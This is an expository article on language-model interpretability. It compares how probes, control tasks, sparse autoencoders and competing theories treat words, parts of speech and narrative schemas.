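# How language models represent words, parts of speech and narrative schemas, and what probing them shows

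## Activations, probes and three kinds of concept

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its prediction, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to establish what those numbers represent, often by looking for concepts. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey studies of concepts as varied as words beginning with "anti-", direct objects and legal terminology. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept broadly enough to cover all of these, as a distinct unit of information that one can recognise again in another context.

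Three kinds of concept lie far apart on that range: the particular word; the part of speech, which is a word's grammatical class in context, such as noun or verb; and the narrative schema, a typical pattern of events with roles for participants, which many different stories can fill. Researchers have not given them equal attention. *Holmes*, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, reviewed 274 studies that probed language models for linguistic knowledge. Of the 289 tasks in those studies, researchers had tested part of speech on the most models. They therefore developed the standard tools and precautions around a label that attaches to a single word. How well these work for something as spread out as a story is an open question.

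### From a sentence to activations

Take the sentence "The walk tired her." A model first cuts it into tokens, the units it reads. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one; suppose that here each word is one token and the full stop is a fifth. For every token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers whose length commonly runs into the thousands. Call the vector for "walk" h₀. It is the same vector the model would look up for "walk" in "They walk home", because at this point nothing from the neighbouring words has reached it. (Some models also mix in a marker of the token's position.)

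The vectors then pass through the model's layers, its successive processing steps. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does two things to each vector. An attention module gathers information from other tokens, and in models that write from left to right it can gather only from earlier ones. So "The" can affect the vector for "walk", whereas "tired" cannot. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each vector on its own, with no input from the neighbours. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

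hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP)

The vector hₗ is an activation, which is what the model has computed for one token at one layer. A model with 32 layers produces 32 activations for the token "walk". An activation's depth is how far along the sequence of layers it is.

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so Barez and colleagues can write the activation at any depth as h₀, the word's original vector, plus everything that attention and MLPs have added so far, leaving aside a rescaling step. Activations that researchers search for grammar or plot therefore started out as word vectors. The original vector for "walk" remains a term in the sum at every layer, though later layers may outweigh or cancel it. Any property that depends on context has to come from what the layers add.

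Individual neurons, the units inside an MLP, often respond to several apparently unrelated concepts, so a single neuron's activation is seldom much help in identifying one concept. Researchers therefore tend to look for a direction, a line in activation space along which a concept's presence is assumed to vary. However, a few recent studies report concepts that fit a curved surface better than a line.

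### Linear probes and their baselines

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from activations while the model itself stays fixed. The simplest kind is linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it for part of speech as

ŷ = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the activation of the word in question. The matrix A has one row for each possible label, which makes 45 rows for the tags of the Penn Treebank, a hand-tagged collection of English text. Multiplying a row with h, number by number, and adding up the products gives that label a score. The constants in b shift the scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts A and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. Each row of A is then a direction, and the further an activation extends along it, the more the probe favours the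 corresponding tag.

A multilayer probe adds a step, softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe respond to combinations of properties that no single direction captures. It also lets the probe compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, and much of the debate about probing is about this problem.

Anyone training a probe must also choose the readout position, the token or span whose activations the probe receives. The choice is easy for the part of speech of "walk" but harder for a story of forty sentences, where the last token, the average over all tokens and the tokens that name the hero are all defensible and may give different results.

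A successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the model's activations. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later parts of the model may not use it.

A probe's accuracy on its training examples is almost worthless as evidence, because a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit coincidences in them. Researchers therefore test the probe on examples held out from training. Hewitt and Liang, for example, trained on 39,832 sentences and measured accuracy on a separate set. But a word such as "walk" can appear in both sets, and whatever the probe has memorised about it carries over to the test.

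A probe's test score needs to be compared with a baseline. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If 80 of 100 test passages are stories, always answering "story" scores 80%, so a probe that scores 83% beats the baseline by three points. This baseline is too low for parts of speech, because many English words nearly always take the same tag, and guessing each word's usual tag does far better than guessing the most common tag overall.

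The untrained-model baseline is a stricter test. It uses the same kind of probe, trained on activations from a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still carry the input words in scrambled form. Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. For the baseline, they fed ELMo's own word vectors through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe for part of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on the resulting activations, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer.

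That comparison alone doesn't show that training taught the second layer almost nothing about parts of speech, because a probe with plenty of data can apparently make up for what the activations lack. Zhang and Bowman had already found nearly equal accuracies for trained and untrained networks, and had shown that the trained ones did clearly better when the probe had fewer training examples.

### Control tasks and selectivity

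Hewitt and Liang addressed this difficulty with the control task, a task with meaningless labels that measures how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each distinct word a random tag from the same 45, keeping the frequencies of the real tags. For example, every occurrence of "walk", whether noun or verb, might carry the tag for prepositions. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with such labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its activation and remembering that word's tag.

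Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. This second probe could learn an arbitrary assignment of tags to words almost as well as the real tags, so its 97.3% is poor evidence of anything about ELMo.

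| Source of activations | Linear probe, accuracy | Linear probe, selectivity | One-hidden-layer probe, accuracy | One-hidden-layer probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. The first layer has slightly higher accuracy than the second, which barely beats the untrained network, but the second layer has much higher selectivity than either the first layer or the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that probes on the untrained network and the first layer rely on word identity, which is easier to recover there, while the second layer's accuracy has to come from something the model computed. Their results fit this hypothesis.

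The treebank tags "Systems" as a singular proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", but the multilayer probe often tagged it as plural. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe built its own category by combining a sign that a word is plural with a sign that it is a name. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

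Control tasks soon drew objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that a control task always gives a word like "love" the same tag, though it can be a noun or a verb, so the task is nothing like language and is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputed the premise that only the probe can solve a control task. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Under the usual interpretation, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had shown the opposite.

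The objection seems at least partly right. Each word's random tag depends only on the word, and activations do encode the word. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily a word's identity can be decoded from its activation. This is a nuisance when studying grammar but useful when comparing levels, because the linear probe's control accuracy of 71.2% is evidence that word identity is linearly decodable from ELMo's first layer.

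Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring effort instead of accuracy. They count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed for the probe itself. A property that only a complicated probe can extract takes more bits, so there is less need to tune the probe until it becomes selective. Voita and Titov tried this on a multilayer probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, without changing its settings.

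Researchers still use control tasks. Waldis and colleagues check their probes with both control tasks and information-theoretic methods, and Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines among the standards for probing. Current studies adapt the idea to new shortcuts that probes might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the study's controls shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average margin was about 0.28 in a LLaMA model and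 0.26 in a Qwen model.

So the control has to match the shortcut the probe might use. The likely shortcut for parts of speech is the identity of the word, while for stories it is more likely to be vocabulary or topic. Assigning a random label to each word doesn't help when the real label applies to a whole text.

### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

A probe finds only what its labels specify. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors drawn from a large learned set. In the version that Barez and colleagues treat as standard, an encoder turns the activation h into a list of strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

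z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz

E, c and D are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is several times longer than h, but most of its entries are zero for any given token. Each column of D is a direction, and these directions are the SAE's features. An entry in z gives the strength of the corresponding feature in this activation. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths, with k usually between 32 and 150.

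The features come without names, so a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and writes a short description, such as "legal clauses". These descriptions are not fully reliable. Feldhus and Kopf recount an early attempt to describe every neuron of the model GPT-2 XL in this way. The researchers scored each description by how well a second model could use it to predict the neuron's activity, and only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Features are generally easier to describe than neurons, but the procedure is the same. SAEs can also miss parts of broad categories, because a general feature may not activate where a more specific one has absorbed its direction. A feature for nouns, for example, might miss the nouns that a feature for place names already covers. In some comparisons SAEs have also done worse than plain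 linear probes.

Ablation removes a component or a direction to see how the model's behaviour changes. To ablate a direction w, one replaces the activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which removes the part of h along w. A drop in performance indicates that the model was using what was removed, but unchanged performance proves little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

### A word, its class and its story

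A language model has little to compute in order to represent a word. The token "walk" determines h₀, so a probe for the word only has to recover what the input supplied. This is less simple when a word is split into several tokens or when the probe reads a much later layer, but the input still contained the information.

The model's input does not include a word's part of speech. The vector for "walk" is the same in "They walk home" and "The walk tired her", so the information that marks it as a verb in one and a noun in the other has to come from the surrounding words. Many words have only one part of speech, so a probe can often predict the label from the word's identity alone. This makes it hard to tell whether activations represent a part of speech separately from the words that belong to it. The labels are also partly a matter of convention. The Penn Treebank divides nouns into singular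 and plural, common and proper, and it tags "rental" in "rental equipment" as an adjective, whereas the linear probe tended to label such words as nouns. Part of speech is different from grammatical role, which is a word's function in its sentence. "Walk" is the subject in "The walk tired her" and the object in "She enjoyed the walk", but it is a noun in both.

A narrative schema spans many sentences, and the idea comes from research that long predates current language models. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) introduced the script to account for what people know about everyday situations, and described a program, SAM, that used scripts to understand text. Their best-known example, the restaurant script, has participants (customer, waiter, cook), a sequence of events (entering, sitting down, asking for the menu), and the conditions and results of each event. A reader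 who knows the script can fill in what a story about a restaurant leaves out. Researchers had to write each script by hand, and the systems built on scripts were brittle outside their own domain.

Chambers and Jurafsky (2008), in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, set out to learn such knowledge from newspapers. Their narrative chain is a partly ordered set of events that share one participant, the protagonist. Each event is a verb together with the protagonist's grammatical role. In the chain for a prosecution, someone pleads (subject), admits (subject), is convicted (object) and is sentenced (object). To find chains, a program parsed about a million articles, worked out which expressions refer to the same person or thing, and counted how often two events shared a participant. It scored each pair by pointwise mutual information:

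pmi(e₁, e₂) = log [ P(e₁, e₂) / (P(e₁) P(e₂)) ]

The score is high when two events share a participant much more often than expected from their separate frequencies. A second program estimated which events come before others.

To test the chains, Chambers and Jurafsky removed one event from a real news story and had the program rank candidate verbs to fill the gap. Over 740 such tests, with some 9,000 candidates each, the missing verb ranked 1,160th on average, compared with 1,826th for a baseline that counted only whether verbs occur in the same document. Following a participant clearly helps, but the method is still far from reliably predicting the missing event. Chambers and Jurafsky do not claim that people could do so either.

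A chain with a single protagonist leaves out useful information about participants. Given the events *hunt*, *use*, *accuse*, *suspect* and *search*, the program ranked *fly* above the much more plausible *charge* because *fly* had shared a participant with each of the five in the text it processed, and it didn't account for the type of participant. It also didn't account for anyone else in the scene. If we consider only who gets arrested, *convict* seems closer to *arrest* than *capture* does, but *capture* fits better when we also consider who does the arresting, since police capture and judges convict.

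Chambers and Jurafsky (2009), in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Schemas and their Participants*, dealt with both problems by recording the type of each participant and merging several chains into one narrative schema. Their opening example has four roles, A for police, B for suspect, C for plea and D for jury:

- A searches B
- A arrests B
- B pleads C
- D convicts B
- D acquits B
- D sentences B

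Two invented news items fit the schema. In the first, customs officers (A) search a lorry driver (B) and arrest him; he pleads guilty and a judge sentences him. In the second, federal agents (A) arrest a senator's aide (B), she pleads not guilty, and the jury acquits her. Neither item uses all six events, and no item could sensibly end in both a conviction and an acquittal, so the schema covers the different courses a case can take. B is the object of *arrest*, the subject of *plead* and the object of *acquit*. No single word or part of speech corresponds to the role of suspect, which stays the same while B's grammatical role changes.

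A verb joins a schema most easily when the schema has a place for all the verb's participants. *Search* fits this schema well because police search suspects, and the schema has chains for both, but *pull over* fits badly because police pull over cars, which have no chain there.

The 2009 schemas are unordered, because Chambers and Jurafsky left order for later work. A probe could therefore in principle find such a schema in a model that doesn't represent the sequence of events. The examples came from the *New York Times*, and most of the highest-scoring schemas concern business, politics, crime or food, so a probe for them would look for what is typical in a certain kind of newspaper.

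A schema is also more than a list of verbs. *Event Representations with Tensor-based Compositions* (Weber, Balasubramanian and Chambers, 2017) gives the pair "she threw a football" and "she threw a bomb", which share three of their four words but belong to different scenarios. The paper uses such cases to test whether a method places "police catch robber" closer to "authorities apprehend suspect" than to "police catch disease", as it should. Averaging the word vectors got 5.2% of cases right, far below the 50% expected by chance, because phrases that share words have similar averages. The best method in the study, which multiplied the vectors of the verb and participants together, got 43.5%. The test is deliberately hard and the word vectors are of an older type, but the effect of shared wording is the thing to watch for in any claim to have found story structure.

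Narrative schemas have no equivalent of the treebanks that exist for parts of speech. There is no agreed list of schemas, tokens do not each carry a schema tag, and one label may apply to a whole text. Some studies instead measure narrativity, the degree to which raters judge that a text has the properties of a story. Waldis and colleagues applied 208 datasets to 59 models and found linguistic competence more pronounced for the structure of words and sentences than for discourse, their category for phenomena such as rhetorical structure that depend on the wider text. The models may not explain the whole gap, because discourse labels are also harder to define and to read out.

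Ranking the levels from concrete (words) to abstract (stories) uses "concrete" to mean close to the input. Psychologists call a word concrete if it names something perceptible, so "banana" is concrete and "justice" is abstract. In the first sense, the two words are equally concrete to a language model, because both appear directly in its input. Barez and colleagues use the psychologists' sense when they report that concreteness helps predict the order in which children acquire words, whereas the main predictor for language models is how often a word occurs in the training text.

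## Four views of how words, grammar and stories are represented

A model receives words in its input, has to infer parts of speech from context, and can detect a narrative schema only across many sentences. Researchers disagree about whether this difference affects how the model represents each. On the shared-code view, it matters little because any concept is a direction in activation space, so the same tools work at every level. The hierarchy view holds that models build from words to grammar to larger meaning through successive layers. On the difference-in-kind view, structure lies in how parts are bound together, or in a process spread over the whole text, so a search for single directions will miss it. Sceptics doubt the evidence, because a probe's results may reflect its training labels or surface cues and reveal little about the model.

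Few researchers hold only one of these views, and many assume one just to run an experiment. The shared-code view rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. A substantial fraction assume the hypothesis mainly to justify linear methods.

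### Concepts as directions

In 2013 researchers noticed a regularity in the word vectors of an early language model. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". One fixed vector v therefore led from a masculine noun to its feminine counterpart:

h("queen") ≈ h("king") + v

Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, turned this observation into a definition. They start from counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words or texts that differ in one concept and are otherwise alike. For the concept "plural", the pairs might be "dog" and "dogs", "idea" and "ideas", and so on. As Lee and colleagues summarise the definition, it makes three demands on a concept:

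- The differences within its pairs all lie in one shared subspace, which in the simplest case is a single direction.
- A linear probe can measure the concept.
- Adding a vector along the direction changes the concept in the model's output.

Park and colleagues showed that these demands are equivalent given a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors. They found directions in LLaMA-2 for gender, plurality, translation from English to French, and the relation between a country and its capital. They did not find one for the relation between a part and its whole.

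The hypothesis also has a more general form, which does not need pairs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes a model's representation of a text x as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each a is the direction of one concept, and each z measures how strongly that concept is present in the text. Only a few of the M strengths are above zero for any one text. An SAE rebuilds an activation in the same way. The main attraction of the shared-code view is that the formula doesn't limit what a concept may be. The word "walk", the category noun and the prosecution schema could all be terms in the same sum, and a researcher could look for all of them with a linear probe or an SAE.

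There are some reasons to expect models to represent features as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can handle directions with little distortion. Networks also regularly rescale their activations, which changes a vector's length but not its direction. Room for features need not be a problem either, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the model both stores and reads them linearly.

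*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) also provides evidence from whole sentences. Acevedo and colleagues collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They averaged the activations of sentences that shared a sequence, expecting the different meanings to cancel out and leave the grammar. To isolate meaning, they averaged the activations of one sentence's translations into six languages. Removing the grammatical average made grammatically matched pairs much less similar in DeepSeek-V3, and removing the average for meaning did the same to paraphrases. A linear operation had therefore removed part of a whole sentence's grammar or meaning. As a control, they removed the average for the wrong grammatical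 pattern, which generally had less effect, although it had a strong effect in the middle layers that they don't explain.

The claim that models represent every concept as a direction is almost certainly false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim, that models represent some concepts as directions, is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those concepts. Even results on the famous word pairs depend on the test. One set of word vectors scored 75% on an early collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that anyone claiming linearity has to specify the model, layer, concept and data. By that standard, finding a direction for plurality is not evidence that a model represents plots as directions.

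The word "direction" also has several meanings. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish a displacement, which we add to an activation, from a probe's weights, which we multiply with an activation to get a score. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they change differently when we rescale the activations. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and we multiply the first by ten in every activation. A displacement of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but probe weights of (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to keep the scores the same. The two vectors were identical before the rescaling and now point in quite different directions. So even if a probe detects story structure, adding its weights to an activation may not change the story.

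The definition by pairs is also hard to apply beyond single words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that Park and colleagues' method requires concepts with two values that a pair of single tokens can express, such as "male" and "female". Truthfulness does not correspond to any particular pair of tokens. Narrative schemas seem even harder to handle this way. Turning a story about a prosecution into one about a rescue means changing most of its verbs and participants, so the two texts differ in far more than the schema.

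Parts of speech pose a smaller problem. If a word's representation is a plain sum, the category "noun" should add the same vector to every noun. But in *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find an additional component specific to each combination of word and part of speech.

### The argument from next-token training

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive linear structure from the way language models learn. They assume that hidden variables z₁, …, z_ℓ generate both the text so far, x, and the next token, y. Each variable is a concept with a fixed set of possible values, and their examples are tense, plurality, sentiment, syntactic role and topic. Writing z for all the variables together, they assume that

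p(x, y) = Σ_z p(x | z) p(z) p(y | z)

so the text so far can inform us about the next token only by informing us about the concepts.

A language model calculates the probability of the next token from its last-layer activation, f(x), and a fixed vector g(y) for each token:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

If we compare two candidate tokens, the denominator cancels and we get

log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

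The log-odds between any two next tokens are thus a linear function of the activation f(x). If f(x) has m numbers, m + 1 suitably different tokens give m equations, which is enough to solve for f(x). Liu and colleagues call the requirement that such tokens exist the diversity condition. The activation is therefore a linear function of next-token log-odds, which depend on the text only through the concepts.

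Two more conditions are necessary to get from tokens to separate concepts. The text so far must almost determine the value of every concept, so that little uncertainty about z remains. The joint probability of all the concepts is then close to the product of their individual probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The probabilities of the concepts must also not change too much from one next token to another. Liu and colleagues prove that under these conditions

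f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

The brackets contain the log-probability of every value of every concept, stacked into one list. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. Each column of A is the direction for one value of one concept.

For example, suppose the text so far makes it 99% likely that the sentence is in the past tense and 1% likely that it is in the present. The two entries for tense are then about −0.01 and −4.61. An entry close to zero means the value is almost certainly present, whereas in an SAE zero means it is absent. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the SAE with a network that has no ReLU in its encoder and applies the sparsity penalty only after converting the entries back to something like probabilities.

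To test this network, they used 27 concepts from Park and colleagues, which cover verb and adjective forms, properties of nouns, and translations. For each concept they trained a linear classifier on counterfactual pairs and measured how well the best-matching feature of the new network correlated with it. In the smallest model, the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the best SAE. In the largest, it was 0.81, compared with 0.76. The advantage is modest, and the test can't show that the concepts are linear, because it uses a linear classifier as the standard of comparison. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the differences from SAEs were not statistically significant. A further 23 concepts included sentiment, politeness and factuality, but none of the 50 concepts was a sequence of events.

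The theorem gives the shared-code view its first explanation that covers both grammatical concepts and topics. It would also cover a narrative schema if the schema were one of the hidden variables. However, the theorem requires that the text almost determine every concept, which is much less plausible for stories than for tense. A news item that has only reported an arrest leaves open whether the suspect will be convicted or acquitted, and a good story keeps its reader uncertain for longer.

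The theorem also covers only the last layer, because it relies on the formula for predicting the next token. Lee and colleagues point out this limitation in earlier theories of the same form. But experiments have tended to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch.

### Building upwards through the layers

According to the hierarchy view, words, grammar and larger meaning appear in that order in a model's activations, from early layers to late ones, because each depends on the one before. The layers run one after another, and each can use only what earlier layers have produced. If a model must identify the verb before it can find the verb's subject, it has to compute the part of speech first. Identifying the suspect in a story would in turn require working out who did what in each sentence.

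*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) gave the hierarchy view its best-known form. BERT was an influential early transformer, and the classical pipeline was the sequence of steps in older language software, from tagging words through parsing sentences to interpreting them. *Derivational Probing* (2025) reports a similar order within syntax, where BERT forms small units such as subjects and objects in lower layers than it forms the structure of the whole sentence. Acevedo and colleagues call the pipeline the "emergent consensus" about language models and say that their own results partly confirm it. In one of those results, removing the average for meaning from a sentence's representation hardly affected its grammatical similarity to other sentences, whereas removing the average for grammar affected similarity of meaning more. This fits the hierarchy view particularly well,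 because it would be expected if the model builds meaning on top of grammar.

Some researchers now treat the view as settled enough to build on. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) assigns surface features and syntax to early layers, meaning to middle layers and output prediction to late layers, and cites earlier probing studies to justify calling one layer of its model semantic. However, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that shared wording influences activations most at 40 to 60% of the way through the model, where meaning would dominate under a simple hierarchy.

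The hierarchy view predicts that probes will decode words from the earliest layers, parts of speech soon afterwards, and narrative schemas last, though still before the final layers if those specialise in output. The prediction about narrative schemas is an extrapolation, because most of the work behind this view doesn't study anything longer than a sentence. The hierarchy view is compatible with the shared-code view, since concepts could all be directions and still appear at different depths.

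### Stories as a different kind of structure

A plain sum of concepts leaves out who does what. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that plans to deceive the user and a user who plans to deceive the model, which involve the same concepts with the roles swapped. One remedy is to multiply a vector for each role with a vector for whoever fills it, an idea that *Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics* (2026) traces to Smolensky in 1990. This version of the difference-in-kind view is fairly close to the shared-code view, because several studies have found linear structure in how models bind things together, as *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) notes.

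Bill Benzon, who writes the blog *New Savanna*, makes a more radical case, based on a model's stories instead of its activations. For *A note about story grammars in ChatGPT* (2023), he gave ChatGPT a story, asked it to change the hero or the antagonist, and compared the two versions part by part to see what else had changed. The method comes from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who analyzed hundreds of myths by treating each as a transformation of another.

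In Benzon's starting story, a dragon threatens the kingdom of princess Aurora, who has a beautiful voice and calms the dragon by singing to it. When Benzon replaced Aurora with a prince called William the Lazy, ChatGPT had William's knights deal with the dragon while he advised them from the safety of his castle. When Benzon replaced her with a giant chocolate milkshake, the dragon became a heatwave that melted the kingdom's desserts, and the knights who couldn't defeat it became ice cream and cakes. Benzon hadn't asked for these other changes. He concluded that something must keep the parts of a story consistent with each other.

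His proposal is a pattern with five slots:

| Slot | What goes in it | In Aurora's story |
|---|---|---|
| Donné (French for "given") | The opening situation | A princess with a beautiful voice lives in a kingdom |
| Disturb | Something that upsets the situation | A dragon terrorises the people |
| Plan | A response to the disturbance | Aurora decides to face the dragon |
| Enact | The plan in action | She sings until it is calm |
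| Celebrate | The happy result | The kingdom honours her |

Each slot has its own frame, with further slots that ChatGPT can fill in different ways. The pattern is more abstract than Chambers and Jurafsky's schemas, which list particular verbs, so a dragon and a heatwave can both fill the second slot even though they do different things.

Benzon argues that nobody will understand such a pattern by starting from the network's parameters. He compares this to repairing a word processor by starting from its assembly code, the long list of elementary instructions that the computer carries out. If the spell checker stops working, a programmer looks instead at the spell-checking routine in the source code. The spell checker consists entirely of those instructions, but in the assembly code it is, in Benzon's words, "latent there, but not explicit". He believes that a story's structure is latent in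 a language model in the same way. *At the most general level, what are transformers doing?* (2023) describes the model as having several levels with distinct functions, thoroughly mixed in its parameters and layers. His higher and lower levels, unlike those of the hierarchy view, don't correspond to depth in the network. He thinks researchers have to find the structure in the texts first and then use it as a clue to what the network is doing.

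Benzon explicitly gives interpretability researchers the task of finding the structure in the patterns of weights, so he is not claiming that the network lacks it. He also does not extend the argument to grammar, because he thinks the network implements sentence syntax directly.

The comparison with software holds only in part. Benzon quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, who likens a neural network to a compiled program to explain why one should reverse-engineer it. Engineers do recover routines from compiled code, with effort. But a programmer defined the word processor's spell checker in source code, whereas nobody has written a language model's story routine. Benzon soon recognised this problem and replaced the term "story grammar" with "story trajectory", a path through activation space that passes through the five regions in turn, reasoning that no one designs a network's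 higher levels from above. The revised idea is easier to test because researchers can record activations as the model processes a text.

His evidence is suggestive but limited. It comes from a few stories by one system, whose activations he couldn't see, and he defined the five slots himself. In the retelling experiments, the prompt contained a complete story, so ChatGPT could have kept the order of events by copying it. Copying doesn't explain the heatwave, though the association of milkshakes with melting could.

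Benzon maintains in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply "predicting" the next word* that when ChatGPT opens a story with "Once upon a time", it already "knows" where the story is going and chooses its words accordingly. If so, a stronger prediction follows for stories that a model makes up, namely that activations at the start should contain information about how the story continues, beyond what the opening words give away. Benzon still held in March 2026, in *From grokking to a mature science of and an engineering discipline*, that a model has to learn the structure of texts at several levels, from phrases up to paragraphs and beyond.

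The difference-in-kind view therefore predicts nothing unusual about words or, in Benzon's version, about parts of speech. For narrative schemas, it predicts that a probe applied to one activation, or to the average of many, will mostly pick up what the story is about. The schema's structure should show up only when researchers look at which participants fill which roles or how activations change over the text.

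### What a probe's score might measure

The oldest sceptical objection, as *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) puts it, is that a high score may reflect the probe rather than the representation, and control tasks were an answer to it. But a probe can be too simple to memorise anything and still measure the wrong concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, demonstrates this with a short calculation. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. Compare two scores:

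s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5N

The second score, s₂, is 1.5 for a review that praises both the service and the food, 1 if it praises only the service, 0.5 if it praises only the food and 0 if it praises neither. Every review that praises the service still ranks above every review that doesn't, so s₁ and s₂ both detect good service perfectly by the usual measure of ranking accuracy. But s₂ also depends on whether the review praises the food.

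Klein next looked for this effect in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. He trained many linear scores for concepts such as sentiment or occupation on data in which a second, unwanted attribute agreed with the target 90% of the time. He then edited texts to change only the unwanted attribute, and checked the edits with two other language models. Among service scores statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, changing the opinion of the food moved the score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service in the first model, and by 25% to 63% in the second. Scores that separated surgeons from nurses almost perfectly moved by 9% to 42% of the corresponding gap in the first model when only the person's gender changed. A score's accuracy did not reliably indicate its sensitivity to the unwanted attribute, because the correlation between them was negative in some settings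 and positive in others.

Most of this came from the probe's training data. In ordinary product reviews, writing in the first person is unrelated to whether the review is negative. When Klein selected training reviews in which the two were correlated, the probes relied on first-person words at least as much as on negations, which are in fact more common in negative reviews. When he selected the data so that the target and unwanted attributes were unrelated, the systematic effect mostly disappeared. So a probe can learn a cue from its training examples that is not evidence of how the model connects the two attributes.

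Klein says his claim is narrower than "probes are invalid", and his results support it. Removing the unwanted attribute's direction before training reduced the problem with little loss of accuracy, but this works only if the researcher has thought of the attribute and labelled it. He also tested only linear scores, so it is unknown whether SAE features have the same weakness.

The sceptical view casts little doubt on findings about words, and researchers already have controls that test whether part-of-speech probes rely on word identity. A story probe can exploit topic, genre, length and stock phrases such as "Once upon a time", all of which correlate with plot in natural collections of stories. The sceptic predicts that a story probe will lose most of its accuracy on test stories where these features no longer correlate with plot.

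Surface cues do not explain every success. The probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026) predict which capabilities a request to a model calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a classifier that saw only which words occurred, by 12 to 23 percentage points depending on the type of capability. This is good evidence that the probes do not simply detect which words occur, but it does not rule out surface cues that the classifier could not use.

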